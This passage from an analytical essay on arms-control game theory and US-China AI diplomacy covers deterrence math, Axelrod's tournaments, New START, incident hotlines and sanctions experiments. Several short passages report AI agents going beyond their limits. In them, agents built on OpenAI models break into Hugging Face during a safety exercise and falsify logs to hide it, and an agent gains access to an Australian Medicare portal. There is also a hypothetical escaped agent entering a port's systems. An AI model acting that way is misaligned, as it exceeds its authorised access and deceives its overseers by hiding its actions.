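| 3 | 0.79 | 4.8 periods |
| 6 | 0.89 | 9.2 periods |
| 12 | 0.94 | 17.8 periods |

If a party discounts the future only because the dealings might end, δ^L is the chance that the dealings will still be going when the cheating is discovered. With these payoffs, that chance must be at least 50%.

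Faster detection can deter cheating even when the parties are less sure their dealings will continue. If a period is a month and inspectors need six months to find a hidden training run, they can deter it only if δ is at least 0.89. If they need two months, 0.71 is enough. A larger payoff from cheating makes deterrence harder. Raising T from 5 to 9 raises the minimum δ from 0.5 to 0.75 when detection takes one month, and from 0.89 to 0.95 when it takes six.

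As in the stag hunt, meeting the condition makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. The argument also fails if both parties know when their dealings will end. Neither has anything to lose by cheating in the last period, so both will. They then have no reason to cooperate in the period before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period.

### Axelrod's tournaments

Few governments would end cooperation permanently over a single violation. In the 1980s the political scientist Robert Axelrod looked for better strategies by inviting people to submit computer programs to two tournaments of the repeated game. According to *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (Knight, Campbell and colleagues, 2025), each program played every other program, a copy of itself and a program that chose at random, with the payoffs given above. The first tournament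 had 14 entries and the second had 63. Tit for tat, submitted by Anatol Rapoport, won both. It cooperates in the first period and then copies the other player's last move.

Axelrod thought tit for tat succeeded because it never cheated first, retaliated promptly and returned to cooperation when the other player did. It was also simple to understand and did not try to outscore anyone. But deterring cheating with such brief punishment requires more patience than deterring it with permanent retaliation. A party that cheats once gains 2, then loses 3 in the next period if it goes back to cooperating while the other retaliates. This deters cheating only if 3δ ≥ 2, so δ must be at least two thirds even when discovery is immediate.

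Knight and colleagues restored the surviving programs and ran the second tournament 25,000 times. Tit for tat won about 63% of the reruns. A more elaborate program by Otto Borufsen, which could break out of mutual retaliation, won about 31%. They found that the original mix of entries had favoured tit for tat, and that several lesser-known programs did well against more varied opponents or when errors occurred.

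The tournament's conditions were much easier than those in arms control. Players saw every move immediately and without error, and the announced chance of a game ending after any given move was only 0.346%. By the formula above, a player would have had to hide cheating for about 200 moves to gain from it.

### What one false alarm does

Suppose A and B both play tit for tat, and A's monitors wrongly report that B cheated in the first period:

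| Period | A | B | Reason | Payoffs (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cooperates | Cooperates | A's monitors give a false alarm | 3, 3 |
| 2 | Defects | Cooperates | A retaliates | 5, 0 |
| 3 | Cooperates | Defects | B retaliates for period 2 | 0, 5 |
| 4 | Defects | Cooperates | A retaliates for period 3 | 5, 0 |

The two parties keep taking turns punishing each other, and each averages a payoff of 2.5 per period instead of 3. A second false alarm can leave both defecting at the same time, which reduces the payoff to 1 each. If monitors make no mistakes other than false alarms, both parties will then keep defecting, because each correctly sees the other doing so.

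A party can stop the cycle by forgiving an apparent violation with some probability g. Someone who cheats once gains 2 and then loses 3 with probability 1 − g. If the parties hardly discount the future, cheating still brings no expected gain as long as 3(1 − g) ≥ 2, so g can be as high as one third. At that rate, a false alarm leads to two acts of retaliation on average, and the chance of more than five is about 9%. With a discount factor δ of 0.9, the highest g that still deters cheating falls to about 26%.

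Another remedy is contrition, in which a party that defected by mistake accepts the retaliation without answering it. *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* reports that generosity works very well against players who have not adapted to errors, while contrition restores cooperation faster among players who have. Contrition would suit a laboratory that had actually started an undeclared training run. It wouldn't help after a false alarm, because the accused party would see the retaliation as unprovoked.

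False alarms in AI monitoring could be frequent. In the earlier example, where rounding differences caused one honest record in a thousand to fail, 300 checks had a 26% chance of producing at least one false accusation. If one side ran 300 checks a month and both played strict tit for tat, they would start a needless cycle of retaliation after about four months on average.

Governments are unlikely to draw lots over whether to forgive, but they can get a similar effect by retaliating only after a set number of mismatches. If the threshold is three mismatches in 300 checks, the chance of a false accusation falls to about 0.4% per inspection. The chance of catching a party that has falsified 1% of its records also falls, from 95% to 64%. That is well above the 14% that deterred cheating for a small prize in the earlier example, but slightly below the 69% needed for a large one. Making 450 checks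 with the same threshold raises detection to about 87%, with false accusations at about 1%. Inspectors can still ask about every mismatch, since the threshold applies only to retaliation.

### Checking less as a record builds up

Inspections cost money and expose secrets, so a party with a good record will want fewer of them. *When to (or not to) trust intelligent machines* (Han, Perret and Powers, 2020) examines when it is safe to agree to that. The paper is about people's dealings with chatbots and other software, but it uses the same kind of repeated game. It defines trust as checking less often, which is a behaviour rather than a belief about motives.

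A "trust-based cooperator" starts with tit for tat and checks every move its partner makes, although each check lowers its payoff. Once its partner has cooperated three more times than it has defected, the trust-based cooperator cooperates and checks only some of the time. If a check reveals a defection, it returns permanently to tit for tat. A "trust-based defector" cooperates until its partner checks less often, then always defects.

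In the main version of the model, mutual cooperation is worth 1, exploiting the other 2, mutual defection 0 and being exploited −1. Each check costs 0.25, and the dealings last 50 rounds on average. Putting different rates of checking into the model's formulas gives these average payoffs per round:

| Chance of checking once trust is established | Cooperator paired with another cooperator | Defector paired with a cooperator |
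|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.75 | 0.09 |
| 25% | 0.93 | 0.21 |
| 4% | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| 2% | 0.98 | 1.27 |

Checking one round in four instead of every round saves most of the cost of checking and still makes defection a poor choice, because a defector can exploit the other party for only about four rounds before a check exposes it. Checking even less often saves little more and soon becomes dangerous, since a party gains more by defecting than by cooperating once checks fall below about 3.5% of rounds. The formulas assume that a check always reveals a defection, so inspectors who miss half of all violations would have to check twice as often.

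Han and colleagues then had 100 players choose among five strategies, and players tended to copy whoever earned more. Trust-based cooperation was the most common strategy when a check cost up to about 0.3. It had no advantage over tit for tat when checking was free, and most players defected when checking was very expensive. When the researchers multiplied the stakes by 1,000 and kept the dealings to about 20 rounds, players who built trust to exploit it became by far the most common. Trust-based cooperators recovered when the dealings lasted longer.

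*Disentangling trust from cooperation* (Perret, Han and colleagues, 2026) added accidental defections to its model. A player who does not check every move misses some of these, and so starts fewer cycles of retaliation. Error rates of up to 10% did not reduce the benefit of trust-based strategies, and in the prisoner's dilemma the benefit was greatest at 2% to 3%. But cutting the rate of checking from 25% to 4% reduced cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, while increasing it in the stag hunt. A government that is unsure which game its situation resembles should be slow to give up inspections.

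The model puts cooperators at a disadvantage by letting defectors know exactly when the checking will ease. It also rules out regaining lost trust. A strategy's success among 100 players who copy one another is weak evidence that it would work for two governments, which may not get a second chance after a betrayal. The payoffs in the table are more useful to governments because each depends only on the two parties involved.

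### Matched inspections under New START

The New START treaty gave the United States and Russia equal rights to inspect each other, so each had something to withhold if the other stopped cooperating. It took effect in February 2011 and limited each side to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, each side could make 18 short-notice inspections a year. In ten of these, inspectors could visit an active base, choose one missile and count its warheads. The host could cover the warheads to hide their design. The two countries also exchanged data on their forces and notified each other of changes.

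The United States and Russia each used all 18 of their inspections in the first year of the New START treaty, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. "We are keeping par with each other," said Rose Gottemoeller, who had led the American negotiators, in remarks published by the Arms Control Association. The counts did not have to match exactly, and the US government's *New START Treaty Inspection Activities Treaty Year Two* shows 14 American inspections and 12 Russian ones by October. Over 15 years the two sides exchanged more than 25,000 notifications, according to NPR's *For the first time in decades* (2026).

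The United States and Russia stopped inspections under the New START nuclear arms treaty in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them. In August 2022 Russia refused to readmit American inspectors, complaining that Western sanctions and travel restrictions kept its own inspectors from working on equal terms. Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty in February 2023, during the confrontation over Ukraine, and Russia stopped sharing data. The United States responded that year by withholding its own data and most notifications and by revoking Russian inspectors' visas. It said these countermeasures were reversible if Russia returned to compliance.

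This was close to tit for tat, but it did not bring Russia back. Russia's main grievance was American support for Ukraine, and it apparently valued protesting that support more than having access to American missile bases. Withholding information in return also meant that both sides knew less.

The numerical limits lasted longer. Both governments said they still observed them, even though verification had been largely dormant since 2023, as Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* notes. Reciprocity is one possible explanation. In NDTV's *US And Russia Enter Uncertain Era As Key Nuclear Pact Expires*, the nuclear analyst Mackenzie Knight-Boyle points out that each country could quickly load hundreds more warheads onto its existing forces. Neither could expect to stay ahead for long by adding warheads first. But perhaps neither wanted many more warheads at the time. Their claims of compliance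 were also hard to check, because satellites can count missile silos but not the warheads on each missile.

Putin offered in September 2025 to keep New START's limits for another year if the United States did the same. Washington gave no formal answer, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Thomas DiNanno, the American official responsible for arms control, called a treaty with only one other nuclear power "simply inappropriate in 2026". He cited Russian weapons that New START did not cover and China's growing arsenal, which Russia could not limit by matching American restraint.

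*(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that no dialogue was under way when the six months ended. In November, *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (Blinova, 2026), published by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reported that Putin, Xi Jinping and Donald Trump had agreed in Shenzhen on the need to reduce nuclear risks, which is much less than a limit on weapons.

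In *No Losers*, Perkovich sees a wider pattern in which Russia has tended to cheat on agreements and the United States has tended to leave them. The United States withdrew from a treaty limiting missile defences and from the Iran nuclear deal while the other parties were complying. Many foreign observers concluded that the United States felt powerful enough to leave without serious consequences. Reciprocity cannot restrain a party that cares little about losing the other's cooperation.

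### A decisive lead or a changing one

Advanced AI could end the repeated game altogether. Suppose a hidden training run has a probability q of giving its owner a decisive lead before anyone discovers it, and that the owner then gets 5 in every later period whatever its rival does. The condition for cooperation becomes

δ^L(1 − q) ≥ 0.5

If discovery takes six periods, the required δ rises from 0.89 to 0.92 when q is 0.2, and to 0.97 when q is 0.4. When q is above 0.5, no amount of patience is enough. This is consistent with the trust-based defectors' success when stakes were very high and dealings were short, and with Perkovich's argument that a party becomes interested in cheating or withdrawing once the balance has shifted against it. None of this is evidence that AI will produce a decisive lead, but cooperation can collapse even if it won't, because each party acts on its own estimate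 of q.

If the lead keeps changing hands, reciprocity should become stronger, because a leader that accepts oversight today can expect protection when it falls behind. Suppose oversight costs the leader 1 per period and is worth 2 to the party behind, and let s be the chance that they change places in any period. If breaking the agreement ends it for good, the leader does better by keeping it when

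s ≥ (1 − δ) / δ

If the discount factor δ is 0.9, the chance s that the leader changes in any given period must be at least 0.11 for reciprocity to hold, or one change every nine periods on average. If s is zero, the leader gives something up in every period and never gets anything back.

There is better evidence that the lead in AI changes hands among companies than between countries. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have each topped public rankings of AI models since 2023, and as Askell and colleagues noted, latecomers can learn from a leader's research and mistakes. However, public rankings leave out unreleased models, so they could miss a growing private lead. American companies as a group have stayed ahead of Chinese ones. A US government that expects this to continue has less reason to accept limits now for protection later, while China has more reason to want such limits.

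Changes in the balance of power help only if the parties expect them to reverse. China's nuclear build-up moved the balance in one direction, and the United States responded by letting New START lapse. An AI agreement could face the same pressure if one country pulled steadily ahead, or if a third country caught up and stayed outside the agreement. Finding a hidden training run within weeks would help whichever way the lead moves, because the cheater would have less time to turn the run into a permanent advantage.

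## Incident channels and advance notice between governments

Reciprocity works badly when one party mistakes an accident for an attack and retaliates. Confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that reduce misunderstanding without limiting capability, can prevent some of these mistakes. A government can use an incident channel to explain what has gone wrong and advance notice to explain what it is about to do. In AI, the main worry is agents, which are systems that carry out tasks online by themselves. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who warns that if agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it is unclear how either government would assure the other that it was not attacking.

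### From an incident to an answer

Suppose an American company is testing an agent that escapes and enters the computers of a Chinese port. A working channel would have six parts:

| Part | What has to happen | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Both sides agree which events require a message | If it is too high, nobody sends a warning. If it is too low, serious warnings get lost among trivial ones |
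| Domestic report | The company tells its own government | The company has not noticed, or no law obliges it to speak |
| Contact | Each side names an office and staffs it day and night | The staff lack technical knowledge or the authority to reply |
| Message | The sender proves its identity with codes exchanged in advance | An intruder forges a message or blocks the line |
| Answer | The receiver acknowledges the message and says what it will do | Officials wait for orders, or stay silent in protest |
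| Rules on use | The receiver uses the information only to limit the damage | It publishes the admission or exploits the weakness, so the sender hides the next incident |

Specialists interviewed by VOA disagree somewhat about the threshold. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks a likely trigger is an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other online resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo's threshold would produce earlier but far more frequent warnings. Melanie Sisson wants messages about nuclear command systems to reach the two leaders quickly, which suggests that a channel needs several thresholds, each with its own contact.

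This chain is less reliable than any of its parts. If each of the first five parts works 90% of the time, and their failures are unrelated, a warning gets through and is answered only 59% of the time. If companies report only 30% of incidents, the figure drops to 20%, and a better line between the capitals would do little to raise it.

The receiver must also decide whether to believe the message, since an attacker could claim that its attack was an accident. Suppose Beijing has found the intruder at the port and thinks accident and attack equally likely. If Washington would say it was an accident after 80% of accidents and 40% of attacks, the message raises the chance of an accident from 50% to 67%. A message that arrives before Beijing has noticed anything is much better evidence, because an attacker rarely wants to alert its victim. If Washington would send such an early warning after 50%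 of accidents but only 5% of attacks, the chance of an accident rises to 91%. These percentages are illustrative, but a delay in reporting can make a true explanation less believable for this reason. The message is also more believable if it includes details the receiver can check, such as the addresses the agent used and the time its owner shut it down.

### Why a warning needs less trust than a limit

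The proposed US-China channel would not restrain either country's AI development or change the balance between them, and it has no provisions for verification or enforcement, as War on the Rocks (2026) points out. Joining it is therefore much less risky for a government than stopping a training run.

The stag hunt rule, L / (L + G), gives the minimum chance of cooperation that a benign party needs from the other side. With a loss (L) of 9 from a rival's secret breakthrough and a gain (G) of 1 from a kept limit, it needs a 90% chance. If a warning would bring a loss of 0.1 from embarrassment and a sensible response would bring a gain of 1, it needs only a 9% chance. Even a hostile rival may respond sensibly to a warning because it does not want to fight a war over an accident, so the sender relies more on assurance than on trust.

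A government loses more by sending a warning if the warning reveals something its rival can use. An account of how an agent escaped might show the rival how to get past the same defences, and an admission might give it grounds for sanctions. If the loss in the example grew from 0.1 to 1, the required chance would rise from 9% to 50%. Triolo told VOA that a channel could remain useful during periods of tension, but that how long it lasted would depend on how well the two sides protected sensitive information. They could agree to describe only what the agent did and how to stop it, leaving out the model's code and the developer's methods.

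### The hotline, incidents at sea and notice of exercises

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, some messages between Washington and Moscow took many hours to arrive. The next year, the two governments opened a hotline that carried written messages instead of speech, which gave each side time to translate and think. During the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, the hotline made both governments' intentions clearer, including hostile ones. After Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, President Lyndon Johnson told Moscow that the aircraft he was sending would only investigate. Soviet commanders might otherwise have concluded that the United States was entering the war. Two days later the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, used the hotline to threaten military action unless Israel stopped fighting, and Johnson moved warships closer to Syria.

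War on the Rocks traces the history from the hotline to the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which the two governments agreed to set up in 1987 and whose work was extended to cyber crises in 2013. In October 2016 President Barack Obama used the link to warn Vladimir Putin about interference in the American election. Russia denied any involvement. A warning channel does little to stop a deliberate act, since the other side already knows what it is doing.

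The Incidents at Sea agreement of 1972 dealt with a more frequent danger. American and Soviet ships followed each other closely, and in 1967 an American destroyer collided with Soviet warships on two consecutive days. The agreement required captains to keep clear of each other, use agreed signals and stop aiming guns or missiles at the other side's ships in mock attacks. It also required several days' notice of actions that could endanger ships or aircraft. Naval officers met every year to review complaints, usually without publicity. The US Navy recorded far fewer dangerous encounters in the following years, even though the Soviet fleet was growing. This is some of the best evidence that such measures work, although relations were also improving in the early 1970s. The agreement did not prevent deliberate clashes. In 1988 Soviet warships bumped two American ones that had entered waters in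 the Black Sea that the Soviet Union claimed.

The Stockholm rules of 1986 applied to armies in Europe. The 35 participating states agreed to give 42 days' notice of exercises involving at least 13,000 troops or 300 tanks, and to invite observers to those with 17,000 troops or more. A state that suspected a breach could demand an inspection, and the suspected state had to accept up to three a year. American officers inspected a Soviet exercise near Minsk in August 1987. The rules made it harder to disguise an invasion as training, but they came into force while Mikhail Gorbachev was already reducing tension, so it is hard to tell how much the rules themselves helped.

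Russia later showed how to get around this kind of rule. By 2017 the threshold for inviting observers was 13,000 troops, and Russia and Belarus announced that their Zapad exercise would involve 12,700. NATO governments believed the true number was several times higher. In February 2022 Ukraine used the same set of rules to demand an explanation for the Russian forces near its border. Russia did not answer within the required 48 hours and invaded less than two weeks later. War on the Rocks argues that departures from expected behaviour can provide early warning even when a measure cannot deter. Russia's silence was such a warning, although Ukraine's allies already had plenty of other evidence.

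Advance notice could be useful in AI because some incidents begin as tests. In July 2026, agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise. VOA, citing Reuters, reports that there were nearly 700 of them and that they falsified logs to hide their activity. If a government knew the dates of such an exercise and had a number to call, it could identify an escaped agent sooner. But a hostile government could also use the notice to time an attack and blame it on the test.

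### Calls that Beijing did not take

The United States and China have had several direct lines for years, but Beijing has often declined to use them when relations were worst. After American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in May 1999, President Jiang Zemin did not take Bill Clinton's call for about a week. In April 2001, after a Chinese fighter and an American surveillance plane collided near Hainan, the American ambassador spent hours trying to reach Chinese officials who could discuss it. The two countries agreed in 2008 to set up a telephone link between their defence ministries, but the problem persisted. China cancelled several sets of military talks after Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in August 2022, and its defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023.

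This silence has at least three explanations. Chinese officers may be unable to speak until the Communist Party's leaders have settled on a position. Refusing to talk is also a way to punish the United States, as Russia did by keeping inspectors out. And some Chinese analysts object to crisis lines in principle, because they think making close encounters safer encourages the US military to operate near China's coast.

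An AI channel might avoid part of this problem if its first reply required no political decision. A technical office could confirm that it had received the message and was investigating while leaders decided what to say. This would not help if Beijing stayed silent to make a point. But Beijing would have more reason to answer a message about an intruder in its own computers than an American complaint.

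### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China held their first government talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. No second meeting followed, according to World Journal's *落實元首共識 中國外交部：將與美展開AI議題政府對話*. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. In May 2026, Xi and Donald Trump agreed to start a new dialogue on AI, according to Global Times' *Chinese, US leaders agree to launch intergovernmental AI dialogue*.

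The dialogue began between 20 and 23 September, during trade negotiations in New York and Washington. In Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*, China's commerce ministry said that Vice Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent lead the dialogue and confirmed that they had held a first session. Foreign policy officials ran the 2024 talks. Putting trade negotiators in charge gives the dialogue two senior sponsors who meet often, but a trade dispute could now disrupt it.

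The governments announced the dialogue and the incident channel at the end of Xi's visit to Washington that week. Their texts, from the White House fact sheet that The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes and the official Chinese account in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), are almost the same:

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | Dialogue on artificial intelligence |
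| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | To exchange views on risks and benefits |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For AI-related incidents |
| Next session | By November 2026 | In November |

The White House also announced that both countries would use the term "super intelligence", which Trump prefers, but the Chinese texts kept "AI". The difference could matter if either government later claimed that the channel covered only the most advanced systems. A separate Chinese account of the leaders' meeting, which War on the Rocks quotes, goes further than the American lines on the dialogue and channel. It includes a call for the two countries to prevent misuse of AI together and to keep AI under human control. Neither text defines an incident, names an office or sets a deadline for a reply. The two governments also agreed to speed up separate work on military crisis communications,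 according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent presented the dialogue as a way to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). He spoke of the two countries alerting each other to "serious incidents", slightly narrower than the September wording. On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi were due to meet in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department tightened its export rules to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in overseas data centres (CNA, *APEC focuses on safe, responsible AI use, China's ex-UN envoy says*). China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected, according to Global Times (2026), but China went ahead with the meeting.

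That decision suggests that the AI talks can survive the kind of dispute that has ended other contacts, though it is only one case, and China was hosting a regional summit that it wanted to go well. The rule also shows that the talks had not eased the competition for compute. Bessent treats the two as separate in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), where he says he wants American laboratories to stay ahead in the race but that an understanding about military decisions has "nothing to do with competition".

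### Shenzhen and the "minimum guardrails"

This military understanding is the most specific result claimed for the meeting of 19 November, and it is known only from Bessent's spoken account. He told CNBC the next day that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" made by AI. In the same interview, he also gave a narrower version, that no "major military operation" should begin without human involvement. Only the first would clearly cover a drone choosing a target. No written statement from the talks included the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Chinese foreign ministry's account calls for keeping AI under human control but mentions no specific limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans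 in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

The phrase "minimum guardrails" is even vaguer. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) used it on the day of the meeting without attributing it to anyone or listing any guardrails. *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) quotes Trump as announcing "joint guardrails" the next day, and as favouring "moderate regulations for safety purposes" as long as they did not destroy trillions of dollars of value. The phrase is probably a journalist's shorthand for these spoken understandings, not the name of an agreed set of rules.

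The Shenzhen meeting was also separate from the November session of the AI dialogue. On 21 November the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that both sides had confirmed the session for 27 November, but there is no confirmation that it took place. There is also no public evidence that the incident channel works yet. Neither government has announced who staffs it, which incidents it covers or whether anyone has sent a test message. The safest assumption is that the two governments have agreed to the channel in principle but have not yet built it.

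### What companies have not told their governments

A government cannot warn another about an incident it has not heard of. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the Australian government did not receive a report of it until September. For those three months or so, a hotline between Australia and any other government would not have helped. If the portal had belonged to China and Chinese investigators had found the intrusion first, the US government might have denied an American connection in good faith and then had to withdraw the denial.

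Sometimes a company does not know that its own AI system caused an incident. OpenAI says it worked out on 20 July that its agents had probably broken into Hugging Face, four days after Hugging Face announced the attack. A duty to report would not have helped before then. Companies would also need to keep logs that their agents cannot alter, and to check quickly whether a reported attack came from their own systems.

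Triolo argues that both governments need domestic reporting systems before they can agree on when to notify each other. In a commentary published by Delo, the researchers Lizzi Lee and Simon Hedlin write that both are far from having them. No American federal law requires AI developers to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government. Some states have passed such laws, but federal bills have stalled in Congress. A government task force is working on ways to report incidents, but it is not a regulator. The companies' voluntary accord with the White House sets no reporting deadlines.

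China's government has more power over its companies, but it divides oversight among the Cyberspace Administration, the industry ministry, the state planning commission and other bodies. Lee and Hedlin add that some agencies lack technical skill, while many of the best specialists work at private institutes that cannot demand access to a company's models or logs. In both countries, a developer that lets anyone download a model's weights may never learn that someone's copy has caused an incident.

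The two governments could fix much of this without trusting each other. Each could pass a law that requires its own companies to report incidents within a few days and gives one office the right to see their logs. The law would be useful even if the other government never answered a message, because each government could protect its own hospitals and power grids sooner.

### Habits of cooperation or a substitute for limits

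Supporters of incident channels hope that modest contacts will make larger agreements easier. Sisson told VOA that even a modest agreement could lay a foundation for later cooperation. The Cold War record is consistent with this. Washington and Moscow signed a partial ban on nuclear tests within two months of agreeing to the hotline. They signed the Incidents at Sea agreement at the same summit as their first limits on long-range missiles. The Stockholm rules got Soviet officials used to foreign inspectors before the INF Treaty of 1987. However, generally improving relations could explain both the measures and the treaties, and the cyber link of 2013 led to no comparable limit.

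Critics fear that such measures let governments look responsible while avoiding anything difficult. War on the Rocks, which favours them on balance, accepts that negotiating them can become an end in itself. The official dialogue that began in Geneva in 2024, for example, never met again. Trump can point to a hotline and guardrails while vowing to oppose any rules that would "control or stifle" AI.

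How much this objection matters depends on whether a stronger agreement is available. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the limited results of September may be close to the most the relationship can bear, and Chan considers an arms control treaty for AI very unlikely for the foreseeable future. If they are right, the channel is displacing very little now. It would start to do harm if either government cited it as a reason to refuse inspections or declarations of training runs, since a channel carries only what the sender chooses to disclose.

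There is more historical evidence that channels help in emergencies than that they build trust. Their value in an emergency is also easier to test. Operators of the 1963 hotline sent each other test messages every hour, so they would have discovered a broken line before a crisis. American and Chinese officials could do the same. They could also rehearse the whole chain by giving a company a simulated incident and measuring how long the warning took to reach the other capital.

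## What experiments show about sanctions and distrustful people

A limit on training runs probably needs penalties to work, though an incident channel can work without them. Large enough penalties can make even a hostile party comply, but parties who distrust each other may not agree to them, and punishment may destroy any trust they have. Psychologists and economists have studied both problems in the laboratory since the 1980s, mostly with students playing for small sums.

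### One round of the public goods game

Most of these experiments use the public goods game, which extends the prisoner's dilemma to more than two players. Four players each start with 20 units of money. Without knowing what the others will do, each player decides how many units to put into a common project and keeps the rest. Every unit in the project pays 0.4 units to each player, including those who gave nothing. In AI, the units could stand for the money and secrecy that four companies give up for a joint testing programme that protects all of them.

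| Players who give all 20 units | Each giver ends with | Each player who gives nothing ends with |
|---|---|---|
| Four | 32 | – |
| Three | 24 | 44 |
| Two | 16 | 36 |
| One | 8 | 28 |
| None | – | 20 |

Each unit a player gives earns the group 1.6 units, but the giver gets back only 0.4 and so loses 0.6. A player therefore ends up 12 units better off by keeping all 20 rather than giving them away, whatever the others do. If all four keep everything, each ends with 20 units instead of the 32 they could have had by all giving everything.

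Many versions add a second stage, in which players see what everyone gave and can pay to punish one another, usually by spending 1 unit to reduce another player's earnings by 3. Suppose three players give everything and the fourth, a free-rider, gives nothing. The three can make free-riding unprofitable by spending 5 units between them, since that takes away 15 and the free-rider gained only 12. But paying for punishment is a second public goods problem. Punishing earns the three nothing in that round, and if the free-rider then starts giving, every other player gains 8 units a round, including any who refused to pay for the punishment. Each would therefore rather leave the punishing to the other two.

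### Distrustful people will pay for penalties

In 1986 the social psychologist Toshio Yamagishi tested whether people who distrust others would help pay for a system of fines. He used a questionnaire to measure how much Japanese students trusted other people in general, and put them into groups of four in which each player could give money to a shared project. In some groups, players could also pay into a fund that fined whoever had given least to the project. Without the fund, distrustful players gave less to the project than trusting ones. When the fund was available, they paid more into it than trusting players did, and they gave more to the project once the fines were heavy.

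Yamagishi reasoned that distrustful people may want mutual cooperation as much as anyone but think it naive to rely on goodwill. Such people are like benign types with low trust, who will cooperate if they are assured that others will too.

Yamagishi later repeated the experiment with 48 groups of four in the United States, and the main findings held. The Americans were more trusting than the Japanese and cooperated more when there were no fines. The two nationalities did not differ in how much they paid to fund fines, although he had predicted they would. Distrust therefore seems to explain differences in support for penalties between individuals better than differences between countries. A country's general level of trust may be a poor guide to whether its government will want strict enforcement.

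In *Civic Engagement as a Second-Order Public Good*, Kamei, Putterman and Tyran had players build a penalty scheme through voluntary effort. Participation stayed high when it cost little compared with the benefits of the public good.

The economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter let players punish each other directly instead of through a common fund. In an experiment in Zurich, published in 2000, 112 students played ten rounds with punishment and ten without, using the payoffs in the table. When the same four players stayed together, they gave an average of 38% of their money without punishment and 85% with it. When the groups changed after every round, the averages were 19% and 58%. The second increase is more surprising, because players who punished a stranger were unlikely to benefit from that person's better behaviour later.

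### Letting players choose the rules

Fehr and Gächter decided which rounds would allow punishment, but in a 2006 experiment Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach let the players choose. The 84 players were divided into groups of twelve. In each of 30 rounds, every player chose between a community without sanctions and one whose members could pay to reward or punish each other. Each community had its own project, which returned 1.6 units for every unit contributed and split the proceeds equally among its members.

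In the first round, only 37% of participants chose the community with sanctions, and they earned less than the others (39.2 units against 44.3). By the last round, 93% had chosen it. They gave an average of 19.3 of their 20 units and earned 51.4, while the few people outside gave 3.2 and earned 41.9.

A sample of 84 people is small, so Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues, in *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited*, repeated the experiment exactly with 1,008 people in seven European laboratories. These are the results for the last round:

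| Laboratory | Chose sanctions | Average giving with sanctions | Average giving without | Extra earnings with sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original study | 93% | 19.3 | 3.2 | 9.5 |
| Zurich | 97% | 19.8 | 2.0 | 8.9 |
| Utrecht | 92% | 18.2 | 2.1 | 7.8 |
| Valencia | 92% | 10.7 | 1.3 | 4.5 |
| Nuremberg | 88% | 18.9 | 3.4 | 8.5 |
| Warsaw | 83% | 18.0 | 2.4 | 4.4 |
| Bologna | 81% | 16.1 | 3.0 | 6.2 |
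| Oxford | 64% | 14.4 | 2.2 | 1.3 |

The results met all the criteria that Lo Iacono and colleagues had set in advance in five of the seven laboratories. In the other two, Oxford and Warsaw, chance could explain the difference in earnings. In all seven, members of the community with sanctions earned less than outsiders over the first four rounds, and in Valencia they did not overtake them until after round 10. Governments or companies that judged an AI agreement by its early results might therefore leave just before it began to benefit them.

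The difference between the communities may partly reflect who chose each one. By the last round, only five of the 144 players in Zurich were still outside the community with sanctions, and they may have been the people least willing to give under any rules. Joining that community was also more attractive than joining an AI agreement would be, because outsiders got nothing from its project. A company that refused to join an AI agreement would still benefit if the members prevented a catastrophe.

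### Players who punish cooperators

Most of the early experiments took place in the United States and western Europe. Herrmann, Thoni and Gachter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, ran the four-player game with 1,120 students in sixteen cities. Each group stayed together for ten rounds with punishment and ten without. Players did not know who had punished them. The table shows average giving, out of 20 units, in seven of the cities:

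| City | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Zurich | 9.3 | 16.2 |
| Seoul | 7.9 | 14.7 |
| Chengdu | 8.0 | 13.9 |
| Samara | 9.7 | 11.7 |
| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

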